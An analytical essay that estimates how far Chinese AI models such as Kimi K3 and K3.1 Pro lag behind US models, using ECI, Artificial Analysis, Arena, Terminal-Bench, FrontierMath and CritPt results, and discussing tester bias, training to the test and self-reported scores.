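Epoch AI had not yet published a score for Kimi K3 when Moonshot announced it, so scaling01 estimated one from the available benchmark results. The estimate was 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. This put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days earlier, so it matched a level that US models had reached 4.4 to 5.3 months before. Fitting smooth lines through each country's frontier models gave a gap of about 6.1 months.

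The same analysis found a much smaller gap on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. That puts the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of about 1.5. The gap on the smooth lines is 2.9 months. Ryan Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" is close to the 1.5-month estimate and well below any gap the ECI supports.

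The two indexes give different results because they emphasize different kinds of work. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was unusually good at these. Epoch AI's early results included hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general capability. This seems fair, and it makes the ECI the better starting point for predictions about fields beyond coding and office work.

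Epoch AI later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, almost two points above the early estimate. The score still fell between the nearest American records, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimated lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months didn't change. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1.

These figures are less precise than they look. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. On the trend line through the American-led frontier, the lower end corresponds to early December 2025 and the upper end to mid-April 2026. Uncertainty about this one score therefore allows a gap of about three to seven months.

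The one-point rule can also make the estimate sensitive to small differences in score. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 1.22 points above Kimi K3, so it counts as better under the rule, and the gap on launch day was 4.4 months. If GPT-5.4 Pro had scored a quarter of a point lower, the two models would have counted as equal. The gap would then have been measured from GPT-5.5 Pro's release in late April, making it 2.8 months. A change of a month or two between estimates is therefore weak evidence that the gap has really changed.

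Even the launch-day figure of 4.4 months was near the smallest gap in Epoch AI's record, so Kimi K3 was a strong release by historical standards. It may not have broken the trend, though, because its preliminary ECI lay exactly on the Chinese trend line, as thezvi pointed out. The later score weakens this argument somewhat, since it was two points higher, which is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's pace. By 1 September no Chinese model had scored higher, and the gap under the one-point rule had grown to 5.9 months simply because time had passed.

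Epoch AI's September scores predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 and all the November releases. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) is the nearest thing to an update. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary American model after 93 days, or about three months, on a new "Progress Index". The article doesn't name the American model or the organisation behind the index, so this is weak evidence.

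All of these estimates use release dates, so they may understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to scaling01. Chinese laboratories presumably also test their models before release, so only the difference between the two delays affects the estimates. scaling01 thinks the true gap could be about a month longer than release dates suggest, because American safety testing is more thorough.

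### Why a percentage is not a length of time

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, such as the 2.7% lead in Stanford's AI Index. It is tempting to read this as a few weeks, but a percentage lead depends heavily on the test. Here are six of the nine results from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
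| SMT 2025 | School mathematics competition | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software tools | 78% | 44% | 34 |

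The same two models are 3 points apart on a mathematics test and 34 points apart on another test. Both scored close to full marks in mathematics, which left little room for a difference to show. CAISI put the overall gap at eight months, but someone who saw only the mathematics result might conclude that China had caught up.

For the same reason, a shrinking percentage gap doesn't always mean that the follower is catching up. Suppose the leader scores 90% on a test and the follower 84%. If both models improve by the same amount on the ability scale over the next year, they would score about 95% and 92%. The lead would fall from 6 points to 3, but the follower would be as far behind in ability as before.

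Converting a gap to months also requires knowing how fast models are improving. Epoch AI found that frontier models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 ECI points a year until early 2025, while reasoning models have improved by about 14. The 5-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 equals a little over four months of progress at the faster rate and ten months at the slower one. If progress speeds up again, Chinese models could fall further behind in ability while the gap in months stays the same.

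### Can a government tester be impartial?

CAISI has a clear conflict of interest because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which wants American companies to win. When the department published earlier results in September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement also gives CAISI a part in securing American leadership in AI.

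CAISI's use of private tests makes the problem harder to resolve, because outsiders can't repeat them. A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* said the DeepSeek result may mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public benchmarks, or simply that the US government found American models win on tests that only it can run. The commenter added that a tester can bias a comparison without fabricating results, by overlooking set-up faults more often for some models than for others.

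The main argument for private tests is that developers can't train on them. If the questions are public, a developer can train its model on them or on very similar ones, which raises the model's score more than its ability. Epoch AI, a non-governmental group, says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and that its own figures may therefore understate the gap.

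CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai that improved the model's mathematics scores. One of the two non-public tests in the DeepSeek evaluation, ARC-AGI-2, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, and the gap there was almost as large as on PortBench.

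DeepSeek V4 Pro's much lower score on the private test may not mean that DeepSeek trained it to the public tests. It scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pattern, with 73% and 41%. PortBench may just be a harder test that separates strong models from weaker ones better. If so, it still measures the gap between Chinese and Western models more accurately than the public tests do.

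In the capability tests for its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the results may overstate the lead of the products that American laboratories sell to customers.

The best reason to trust the eight-month estimate, at least roughly, is that Epoch AI also scored DeepSeek V4 Pro close to GPT-5 using a different method and mostly different tests. If CAISI were strongly biased toward American models, the two results would probably have differed more. Outsiders still cannot check PortBench, and a second opinion from a Chinese or neutral institute with its own private tests would be useful.

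## Whether a lead in frontend code carries over to other work

Most of the claims in July that China had caught up started from one ranking, Arena's Code Arena: Frontend. Using that ranking to predict results in science, cybersecurity or healthcare assumes that a model that builds better web pages is also better at other kinds of work. For Kimi K3 this mostly wasn't true. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, improved on a wider range of work, but gained far more on tasks where a model operates a computer than on questions that require knowledge and reasoning.

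### How votes become a rating

In Code Arena, two models build a web page from the same request and a developer picks the better page. Kimi K3 had a rating of 1,679, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,618, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a single strength. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B then depends only on the difference between their ratings, R:

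P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. Kimi K3 leads Fable 5 by 48 points, so voters would prefer Kimi K3's page in about 57 of 100 comparisons. Its 61-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol corresponds to about 59 wins in 100.

The Decoder calls this a wide margin, which is fair because the next two models were only 13 points apart. Still, a 57–43 split is a mild preference, and two models need about 200 direct votes before it is clearly more than luck. Kimi K3's rating was also preliminary at launch. But *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Kimi K3 came first in six of the seven frontend categories, so its overall lead probably wasn't a fluke.

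The rating also depends on what voters ask for. If more of them had requested the kinds of page that Fable 5 builds well, the lead would have been smaller, even though neither model had changed.

### What voters can see

According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, the skills that help a model in WebDev Arena, an earlier form of this ranking, are those needed to create "an appealing application that functions as the user intended it to". The standard instructions described every model as an expert frontend engineer and "a great UI/UX designer", which made good looks and ease of use part of the task.

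Voters can judge the layout, typography and animations, and check whether a button does what they expect. *BigCodeArena* (2025) presents a similar platform where people judge code by running it. This is surely better than judging code by reading it, since few people can tell from a program's text whether it works.

After a short trial, the voter usually can't tell whether the page stores passwords safely, could handle ten thousand users at once, or could be extended by another programmer next year. These things matter much more in a hospital's booking system than in a demonstration.

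One of the most popular demonstrations of Kimi K3 had the same limitation. Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, asked a group of Kimi K3 agents to recreate Apple's macOS 27 inside a web browser. thezvi quotes Weinbach's report that, after several hours, every app worked and the page kept voice memos after he closed it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, replied that Kimi was very good at many things, "including making copies of pleasing UI", but had not built macOS. A Code Arena voter shown the copy could reasonably have voted for it.

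### Kimi K3 in other rankings

Kimi K3 did less well in Arena's broader rankings. 0dev's *Kimi K3 leads front-end development as Claude dominates Arena AI rankings*, a short summary on an aggregator site, lists it eighth in coding and 11th overall. Fable 5 led the overall list with 1,508 points, 23 more than Kimi K3. By the same formula, voters would prefer Fable 5 in only 53 of 100 comparisons, so Kimi K3's 11th place reflects a small deficit, smaller than its frontend lead.

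The models differ much more clearly on difficult tasks. Kimi K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved nearly 90%, according to The Decoder. Mollick complained in July that people were judging Kimi K3 by "fairly saturated benchmarks and ELOs" instead of trying it on very hard problems.

Kimi K3's strengths extended beyond web pages. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it came first in July on AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out tasks across business programs such as email and spreadsheets. It also came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

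Kimi K3 also led a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, by a wide margin, but the size of that lead depended on the scoring rule. The headline figure was the share of tasks in which a model met every criterion. When each criterion was counted separately, Kimi K3 led by only 94.6% to 93.6%, thezvi notes. Artificial Analysis has since changed the rule so that a task scores zero if the answer contains any material hallucination (an invented fact that matters). It gives Kimi K3 5.3% under the new rule.

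### The October revision of the index

A composite index should be a better guide to other fields than a ranking of web pages, but its scores depend on which tests it includes. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind the leader, Fable 5. Three weeks after its release, Claude Opus 5 led with 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That brought the gap back to three points. The gap widened to 12 points in version 5, which Artificial Analysis published four days later. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46.

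The models were the same, so the tests must explain the change. Artificial Analysis emphasised that 60% of version 5 uses private test sets or held-out answers. It also made some of the tests harder and moved weight towards fields where Kimi models were already weak, so the change doesn't by itself show that K3.1 Pro does worse on tests that Moonshot couldn't train on.

Scores on individual tests can roughly separate these causes. The table compares K3.1 Pro with Opus 5.5, using version 4 scores from Franzen and version 5 scores from Artificial Analysis. The last column multiplies each gap by the test's weight to show how much the revision added to the overall gap.

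| Change in version 5 | Test data | Opus 5.5's lead before | Opus 5.5's lead after | Added to the overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science comes in at 15% | Public | – | 25 points | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 comes in at 15% | Private | – | At least 18 points | At least 2.7 |
| HLE-Diamond replaces Humanity's Last Exam at 10% | Public | 9 points | 31 points | 2.2 |
| A hard part of CritPt v2 replaces CritPt at 10% | Private | 7 points | 16 points | 0.9 |
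| GDP.pdf, a test of reading long documents, falls from 10% to 5% | Public | −5 points | −5 points | 0.3 |

The FrontierCode figure is a minimum because it comes from an indirect comparison. Artificial Analysis counted K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, and the best open-weight score on FrontierCode 2.0 was 28%, from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. K3.1 Pro therefore scored no more than 28%, at least 18 points below Opus 5.5's 46%.

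The changes add up to almost ten points, but the gap grew by nine. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could the three tests that Artificial Analysis dropped, if Opus 5.5 had a small lead on them.

Private data seems to explain less than half of the change. Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, where K3.1 Pro was furthest behind, are both public, and together they added about six points. K3.1 Pro also did well on some private tests, such as AutomationBench-AA, where it beat Opus 5.5 by 73% to 70% on tasks that Artificial Analysis doesn't release.

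Harder tasks explain part of the rest, although a test can drop its easier problems and still produce higher scores. The new CritPt score leaves out 30 physics problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. Even so, K3.1 Pro's score rose from 25% to 45%, and Opus 5.5's from 32% to 61%, presumably because models can now run code while they work. The gap between the two models grew from 7 to 16 percentage points.

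The choice of subjects had the largest effect. Artificial Analysis removed a test of general office work on which K3.1 Pro was almost level with Opus 5.5, and added research tasks and demanding repository work. Moonshot's own launch figures, public on 23 October, had already put K3.1 Pro 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test the index didn't yet include.

Models from outside China can have this profile too. Mistral Large 4, a French open-weight model, scores 40.6 in knowledge work and only 13.0 in science, according to Raschka's *aa intelligence index*. Office tasks may be easier for any laboratory behind the frontier to teach its models.

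Version 5 is the better starting point for a forecast about science, because a quarter of its weight goes to scientific work. Someone choosing a model for office work could reasonably prefer version 4.3.2. A gap of three or 12 points depends as much on the mix of tests as on the models.

The version 5 gap is about the same in the newest figures. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points. It trailed GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 by the same margin in October, so the report may not include the American models released in November. Moonshot AI has now published the weights on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. This matters for comparisons of open and closed models because the best downloadable models on 27 October scored only 32.

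### From 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench

Results on Terminal-Bench are the best evidence that Chinese models can improve quickly outside frontend code. Its tasks cover software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. The model types commands into a computer and completes a task only if the result passes every check.

Kimi K3 scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 12.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench had a weight of 10% in the composite index, so the change of test alone lowered Kimi K3's index score by about seven points, more than half of its fall from 57 in July to 44 in October.

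These two results are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis ran the 89 tasks of version 2.1 with one harness (the program that passes commands between the model and the computer) and the 66 tasks of version 4.0 with another. It also gave models at least two hours per task in version 2.1, but used each task's own time limit in version 4.0. Kimi K3 is slow, averaging nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase according to Artificial Analysis, so it may have run out of time on some version 4.0 tasks.

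The older score was also a poor measure of Kimi K3's strength, because version 2.1 had become so easy that it no longer separated the leading models. In Moonshot's model card for Kimi K3, six Chinese and American models score between 82.7% and 88.8% on version 2.1.

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro can be compared much more directly, because Artificial Analysis ran both on version 4.0 with the same harness. The score rose from 13% to 67%, which put K3.1 Pro in first place. Moonshot AI did not exaggerate this result, since its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a slightly lower 65.7%, just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

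The gain of 54 percentage points in three months is larger than on any other test. The table compares the two Kimi models, and its last column shows how many times larger the odds of success became. This is a fairer measure than the difference in points when the starting scores are far apart.

| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | General tasks at the command line | 13% | 67% | 14 |
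| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at the command line | 8% | 34% | 6 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business programs | 58% | 73% | 1.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | Exam questions | 27% | 37% | 1.6 |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon (Moonshot's own test and scores) | Long programming tasks | 56% | 61% | 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Exam questions | 47% | 52% | 1.2 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 23% | 25% | 1.1 |
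| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% | 1.1 |

Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro uses the same base as Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", and that it improved in every one. The table partly supports this, because every score went up. But the two largest gains by far were on command-line tasks, and several of the others were small.

The most informative row is Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, where K3.1 Pro gained five points. It should have gained more if it had become a vastly better programmer. Kimi K3 also solved 43.6% of the tasks on FrontierCode 1.1, another demanding programming test, so its 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 looks unusually low. Moonshot probably fixed a specific weakness, such as slow work or trouble with the strict checks, and also trained the model heavily on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

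Command-line tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the results, so a laboratory can generate thousands of practice tasks and score them without human graders. This training produces a real skill, which partly carried over to scientific research. Kimi K3 could do almost none of the research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, while K3.1 Pro could do a third of them. But K3.1 Pro scored 29 points below GPT-6 Astra, which it had beaten on the general version of Terminal-Bench.

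The lead on Terminal-Bench didn't even extend to all programming. The tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 ask for a change to a real open-source project, and the test measures whether the people who maintain the project would accept it. An attempt scores zero if it fails any of the essential checks. K3.1 Pro was at least 18 points behind Opus 5.5 here, on the same day that it led Terminal-Bench 4.0. (Kimi K3's 10.9% on FrontierCode 2.0 is no use for measuring its successor's progress, because Artificial Analysis ran it at low effort.)

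There is therefore little reason to expect another 54-point gain in the next three months, or a similar jump in medicine. A laboratory can fix a particular weakness only once, and most medical conversations can't be checked automatically as reliably as code can be tested.

### Training to the test

According to thezvi, some labs used to train models on the benchmark questions themselves, or on the narrow skill that a test covered, but better tests have made this less rewarding. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon adds that many companies now keep their own private tests. Labs can still focus on the kinds of ability that benchmarks measure and neglect the rest, which is partly why thezvi doubted that Kimi K3 was quite as good in practice as on tests.

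HLE-Diamond is a cleaned and refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the original exam and 68% on HLE-Diamond, while K3.1 Pro fell from 52% to 37% and Kimi K3 from 47% to 27%. The two models that fell may have learned answers to the old public questions, which would lose them marks when those questions were corrected or replaced.

K3.1 Pro's score could have fallen without any memorisation if it is weak on knowledge questions and the old exam had fewer of them. Half of the new questions test knowledge, and even Opus 5.5 scored only 58% on those, compared with 78% on reasoning. K3.1 Pro's separate scores for knowledge and reasoning would help to test this explanation. The new exam also has 272 questions with images, whereas Artificial Analysis had used only text questions before, but the images alone wouldn't explain the whole drop. If K3.1 Pro had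 answered every image question wrongly and kept its old success rate of 52% on the other 728, it would have scored about 38%, still slightly more than it did.

thezvi also objects that Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's tests at maximum effort. The footnotes to the model card confirm this, but Moonshot's table shows the main American rivals at maximum effort too. Nor did Kimi K3 spend unusually large amounts of money to get its results. In July it cost $0.95 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. A more serious concern is that Moonshot tested Kimi K3 with its own harness on some programming tests, since a model may do best with the software that its maker designed for it.

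### Scores that companies report themselves

Laboratories in both countries tend to report better results than independent testers find. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, compared 194 pairs of scores. Each pair consisted of the developer's score and a third party's score for the same model on the same test. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6).

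SPAR found no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories in how much they exaggerate their figures (p = 0.29). With 194 pairs spread over many developers, it could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Still, the result is evidence against the common suspicion that Chinese companies' figures are uniquely unreliable. The data go up to March 2026, so they don't include Kimi K3.

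Moonshot's reported scores on two benchmarks were a few points higher than independent results. It reported 88.3% for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Artificial Analysis measured 85.0%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Moonshot's score for K3.1 Pro was about four points above the independent one. But its scores for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also higher, by about four and five points, so the gaps between the three models were nearly the same in both sets of results.

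Exaggerated scores matter most when someone compares a company's own score for one model with an independent score for another. Franzen warns that Moonshot's launch table combined its own tests with results from elsewhere, under different conditions. An error of five points could decide the forecast questions about cybersecurity and healthcare, where the margin for a match is five points. Using the same independent tester for both models avoids most of the problem.

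### How far scores rise together

Strength in one field usually goes with strength in others if the models differ enough. Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 5 gives both an overall score and a Terminal-Bench-Science score for six models. The correlation between the two is 0.99, where 1 means the scores lie on a straight line. The science test is part of the overall score, but removing it lowers the correlation only to 0.98.

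That number is less impressive than it looks, because the six models range from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 32 overall, to Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and weak models tend to be weak at everything. Among the top models, Opus 5.5 leads overall but GPT-6 Astra leads in science. A general score is least reliable as a guide to a single field for these top models, which are the ones that matter in forecasting whether Chinese models will match the best Western ones.

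A broad average is still a much better predictor than a single first place. K3.1 Pro was fourth of the six overall and fourth in science. Its first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have suggested that it led in science too. Kimi K3's first place in frontend code was even less informative, because it came from a mild preference among people looking at web pages.

A gain in coding probably helps more with work that resembles coding. Cybersecurity is the most likely to benefit, because finding and fixing vulnerabilities involves reading code and running commands, and K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index rose from 41 to 64. Scientific work benefits where researchers use a command line, but physics problems that depend on long reasoning benefit much less. Answering a patient's question has the least in common with building a web page or repairing a program, so coding results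 are very weak evidence of how well a model will do it.

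## Comparing the models in science and mathematics

The best Chinese models nearly match Western ones on graduate-level science questions but are about 30 percentage points behind on research tasks. The rows of the table go roughly from exam questions to research work. Epoch AI produced the FrontierMath scores, and Artificial Analysis produced the rest.

| Test | Kimi K3 (July) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Best Western score |
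|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice science questions | 93.5% | – | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| HLE-Diamond: obscure expert questions | 27% | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: research-level mathematics | 39% | – | Nearly 90% (July) |
| CritPt: research-level physics, without tools | 23% | 25% | 36% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| CritPt v2, hard part: research-level physics, with code | 40.5% | 45% | 72% (GPT-6 Astra) |
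| Terminal-Bench-Science: research tasks at a computer | 8% | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Most of these results date from October or earlier. Qwen4-Max is newer and could turn out to be better at science than K3.1 Pro.

### Exam questions

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. PhD-level experts get 65% right and skilled non-experts only 34%, even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Kimi K3 scores less than three points below GPT-6 Astra, a gap of between five and six questions. The margin of error on that gap is about four points, so the test can't show which model is better.

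Much cheaper models also do well on GPQA. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a light model from July, scored 91%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A high GPQA score is therefore very weak evidence of who leads in science.

HLE-Diamond's questions also have definite answers but are far more obscure. One question in the original Humanity's Last Exam asks for a translation of a Roman tombstone inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

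At least three Western models beat K3.1 Pro on HLE-Diamond. It trails Opus 5.5 by 31 points, and Artificial Analysis reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Other Chinese models are probably further behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39% on the original HLE, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*, while K3.1 Pro scored 52%.

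Scientists also need a model to decline a question rather than answer it wrongly. Kimi K3 did badly on this at its low effort setting in a separate test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. It answered 42% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 77% of the rest instead of declining. It might do better at high effort.

### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of original problems by professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Under the instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each before submitting a final answer. The answer has to be something a computer can check, such as a number or a formula. The model doesn't have to prove its answer, so it can sometimes succeed by computing small cases and guessing the pattern.

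Tier 4 had 48 problems until June 2026, when Epoch AI removed seven and corrected 12 others. If 41 remain, Kimi K3 solved about 16 and the best Western models about 36.

The gap in points is large, but it opened quickly. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro set the Tier 4 record with 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Kimi K3 equalled that score a little over four months later, which is close to its lag on Epoch AI's general index. The true lag in mathematics is probably longer, because GPT-5.4 Pro was tested before the corrections, when correct answers to problems with wrong answer keys were marked wrong.

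The Western lead over Moonshot on FrontierMath looks real, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch AI kept back, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic has no such access, and The Decoder names it alongside OpenAI when describing the scores near 90%.

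### Research-level physics

CritPt comes from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Illinois, with contributions from more than 60 researchers. Each problem resembles a small research project with several steps. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, models work on 70 problems without tools, and a server run by the test's developers grades the answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 35.7%, or about 25 problems. K3.1 Pro solves about 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 10. The test is so hard that all the scores are low, which leaves little room for a large gap, so the 11-point gap between Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro is less modest than it looks. GPQA also leaves little room for a large gap, because all the scores on it are high.

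The differences are clearer on the hard part of CritPt v2, where models can write and run code. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and GPT-6.1 Sol 69%, against 45% for K3.1 Pro.

### Research tasks at a computer

Of these tests, Terminal-Bench-Science most closely resembles scientists' daily work. In one task, a model classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using satellite images and an expert's written instructions. In another, it must prove a recent mathematical inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Other tasks involve tumour images, the cosmic microwave background and cracks in machine parts.

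Scientists proposed 920 tasks, and the organisers, led by researchers at Stanford University, accepted 70 for the first release, according to Terminal-Bench. Scoring is all-or-nothing, as on the general Terminal-Bench. In August, Claude Opus 5 led with 30%, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 8.1% and Kimi K3 7.1%.

The task selection probably made the gap look smaller than it was. The organisers rejected tasks that frontier models could already solve easily, and calibrated the difficulty against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the rejected tasks must have been ones that these two American models could solve and weaker models could not.

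The test might favour American models, because one of its leaders, Ludwig Schmidt, works at both Stanford and Anthropic, and because the organisers ran Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 inside Anthropic's software, Claude Code. Neither fact seems to matter much, since an OpenAI model now leads and Artificial Analysis, using its own software, gave Kimi K3 almost the same score (8.1%).

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has a later leaderboard with separate scores for each field. It doesn't include K3.1 Pro, so the Chinese scores below are lower than the best that Chinese models could reach by late October.

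| Field | Tasks | Best Western model | Best Chinese model listed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | GPT-6 Astra, 60% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, 11% | 49 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | Claude Opus 5.5, 61% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 27% | 33 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | GPT-6 Astra, 79% | Kimi K3, 13% | 67 |
| Engineering | 9 | GPT-6 Astra, 70% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19% | 52 |
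| Mathematics | 17 | GPT-6 Astra, 80% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 12% | 69 |

The gap is smallest in the physical sciences, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched Claude Opus 5, a model seven weeks older. It is largest in mathematics, which is consistent with the FrontierMath result. Each field has so few tasks that the order of the other three fields could easily be due to chance.

Snorkel AI gives a margin of 3.2 points, or one standard error, for GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 68.1%. This matches a calculation that treats the model's 210 attempts (three for each task) as independent. But a model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the true standard error could be as high as 5.6 points, which is still small compared with the gap between the two countries' models.

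### Whether the gap shrank between July and October

K3.1 Pro scored higher than Kimi K3 on every science test given to both. However, its gain on the hard part of CritPt v2 was only about two problems out of 40, which could be chance.

It is fairer to compare each Kimi model with the best Western model of its time than to compare both with Opus 5.5, which came out in September, two months after Kimi K3. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3 is 41 points behind Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro is 31 points behind. But any improvement in Kimi would narrow the gap with a fixed Western model, even if the best Western models had improved just as much.

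Terminal-Bench-Science has enough scores to compare Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro with the best Western model available when each came out, although the scores come from two testers. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol for K3's release in July and GPT-6 Astra for K3.1 Pro's in October.

| Measure of the gap | Kimi K3, 16 July | K3.1 Pro, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7% against 22% | 34% against 63% |
| Difference in points | 15 | 29 |
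| Western model's odds of success, as a multiple of the Chinese model's | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Time since Western models were at the same level | More than 7 weeks | 7 to 13 weeks |

The gap in points almost doubled, mainly because both scores moved further from zero, where there is little room for a gap. The ratio of the odds hardly changed. K3.1 Pro's score falls between those of Claude Opus 5, from late July, and Claude Fable 5.1, from early September, which puts it 7 to 13 weeks behind. Kimi K3 scored below Claude Opus 4.8, which was then seven weeks old, so it was more than seven weeks behind. How much more is unknown because the leaderboard has no older Western model.

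K3.1 Pro therefore seems to have kept up with a very fast-moving Western frontier without getting clearly closer to it. A lag of two or three months is short, which the 29-point difference alone does not show. On the original CritPt, K3.1 Pro was seven points behind Opus 5.5 in October and is 11 behind now that Fable 5.2 is out.

In October, the Western leader's odds of success were 3.6 times K3.1 Pro's on the exam questions in HLE-Diamond, 3.3 times on the laboratory data tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and 3.1 times on the physics problems in the hard part of CritPt v2. The similar gaps on such different kinds of work suggest that K3.1 Pro is less able in general, and doesn't just have a particular weakness that Moonshot could fix with more practice on one type of task.

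### Proofs and discoveries

Good test scores don't guarantee useful science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI moved in 2025 from helping with single steps towards replacing entire scientific workflows, but that the best agents scored below 20% at replicating whole papers. By the autumn of 2026, American models had produced results that specialists had to take seriously.

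The clearest case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in the theory of computing. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that involves setting *n* variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula is satisfied. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, so each additional variable multiplies the work by a constant factor.

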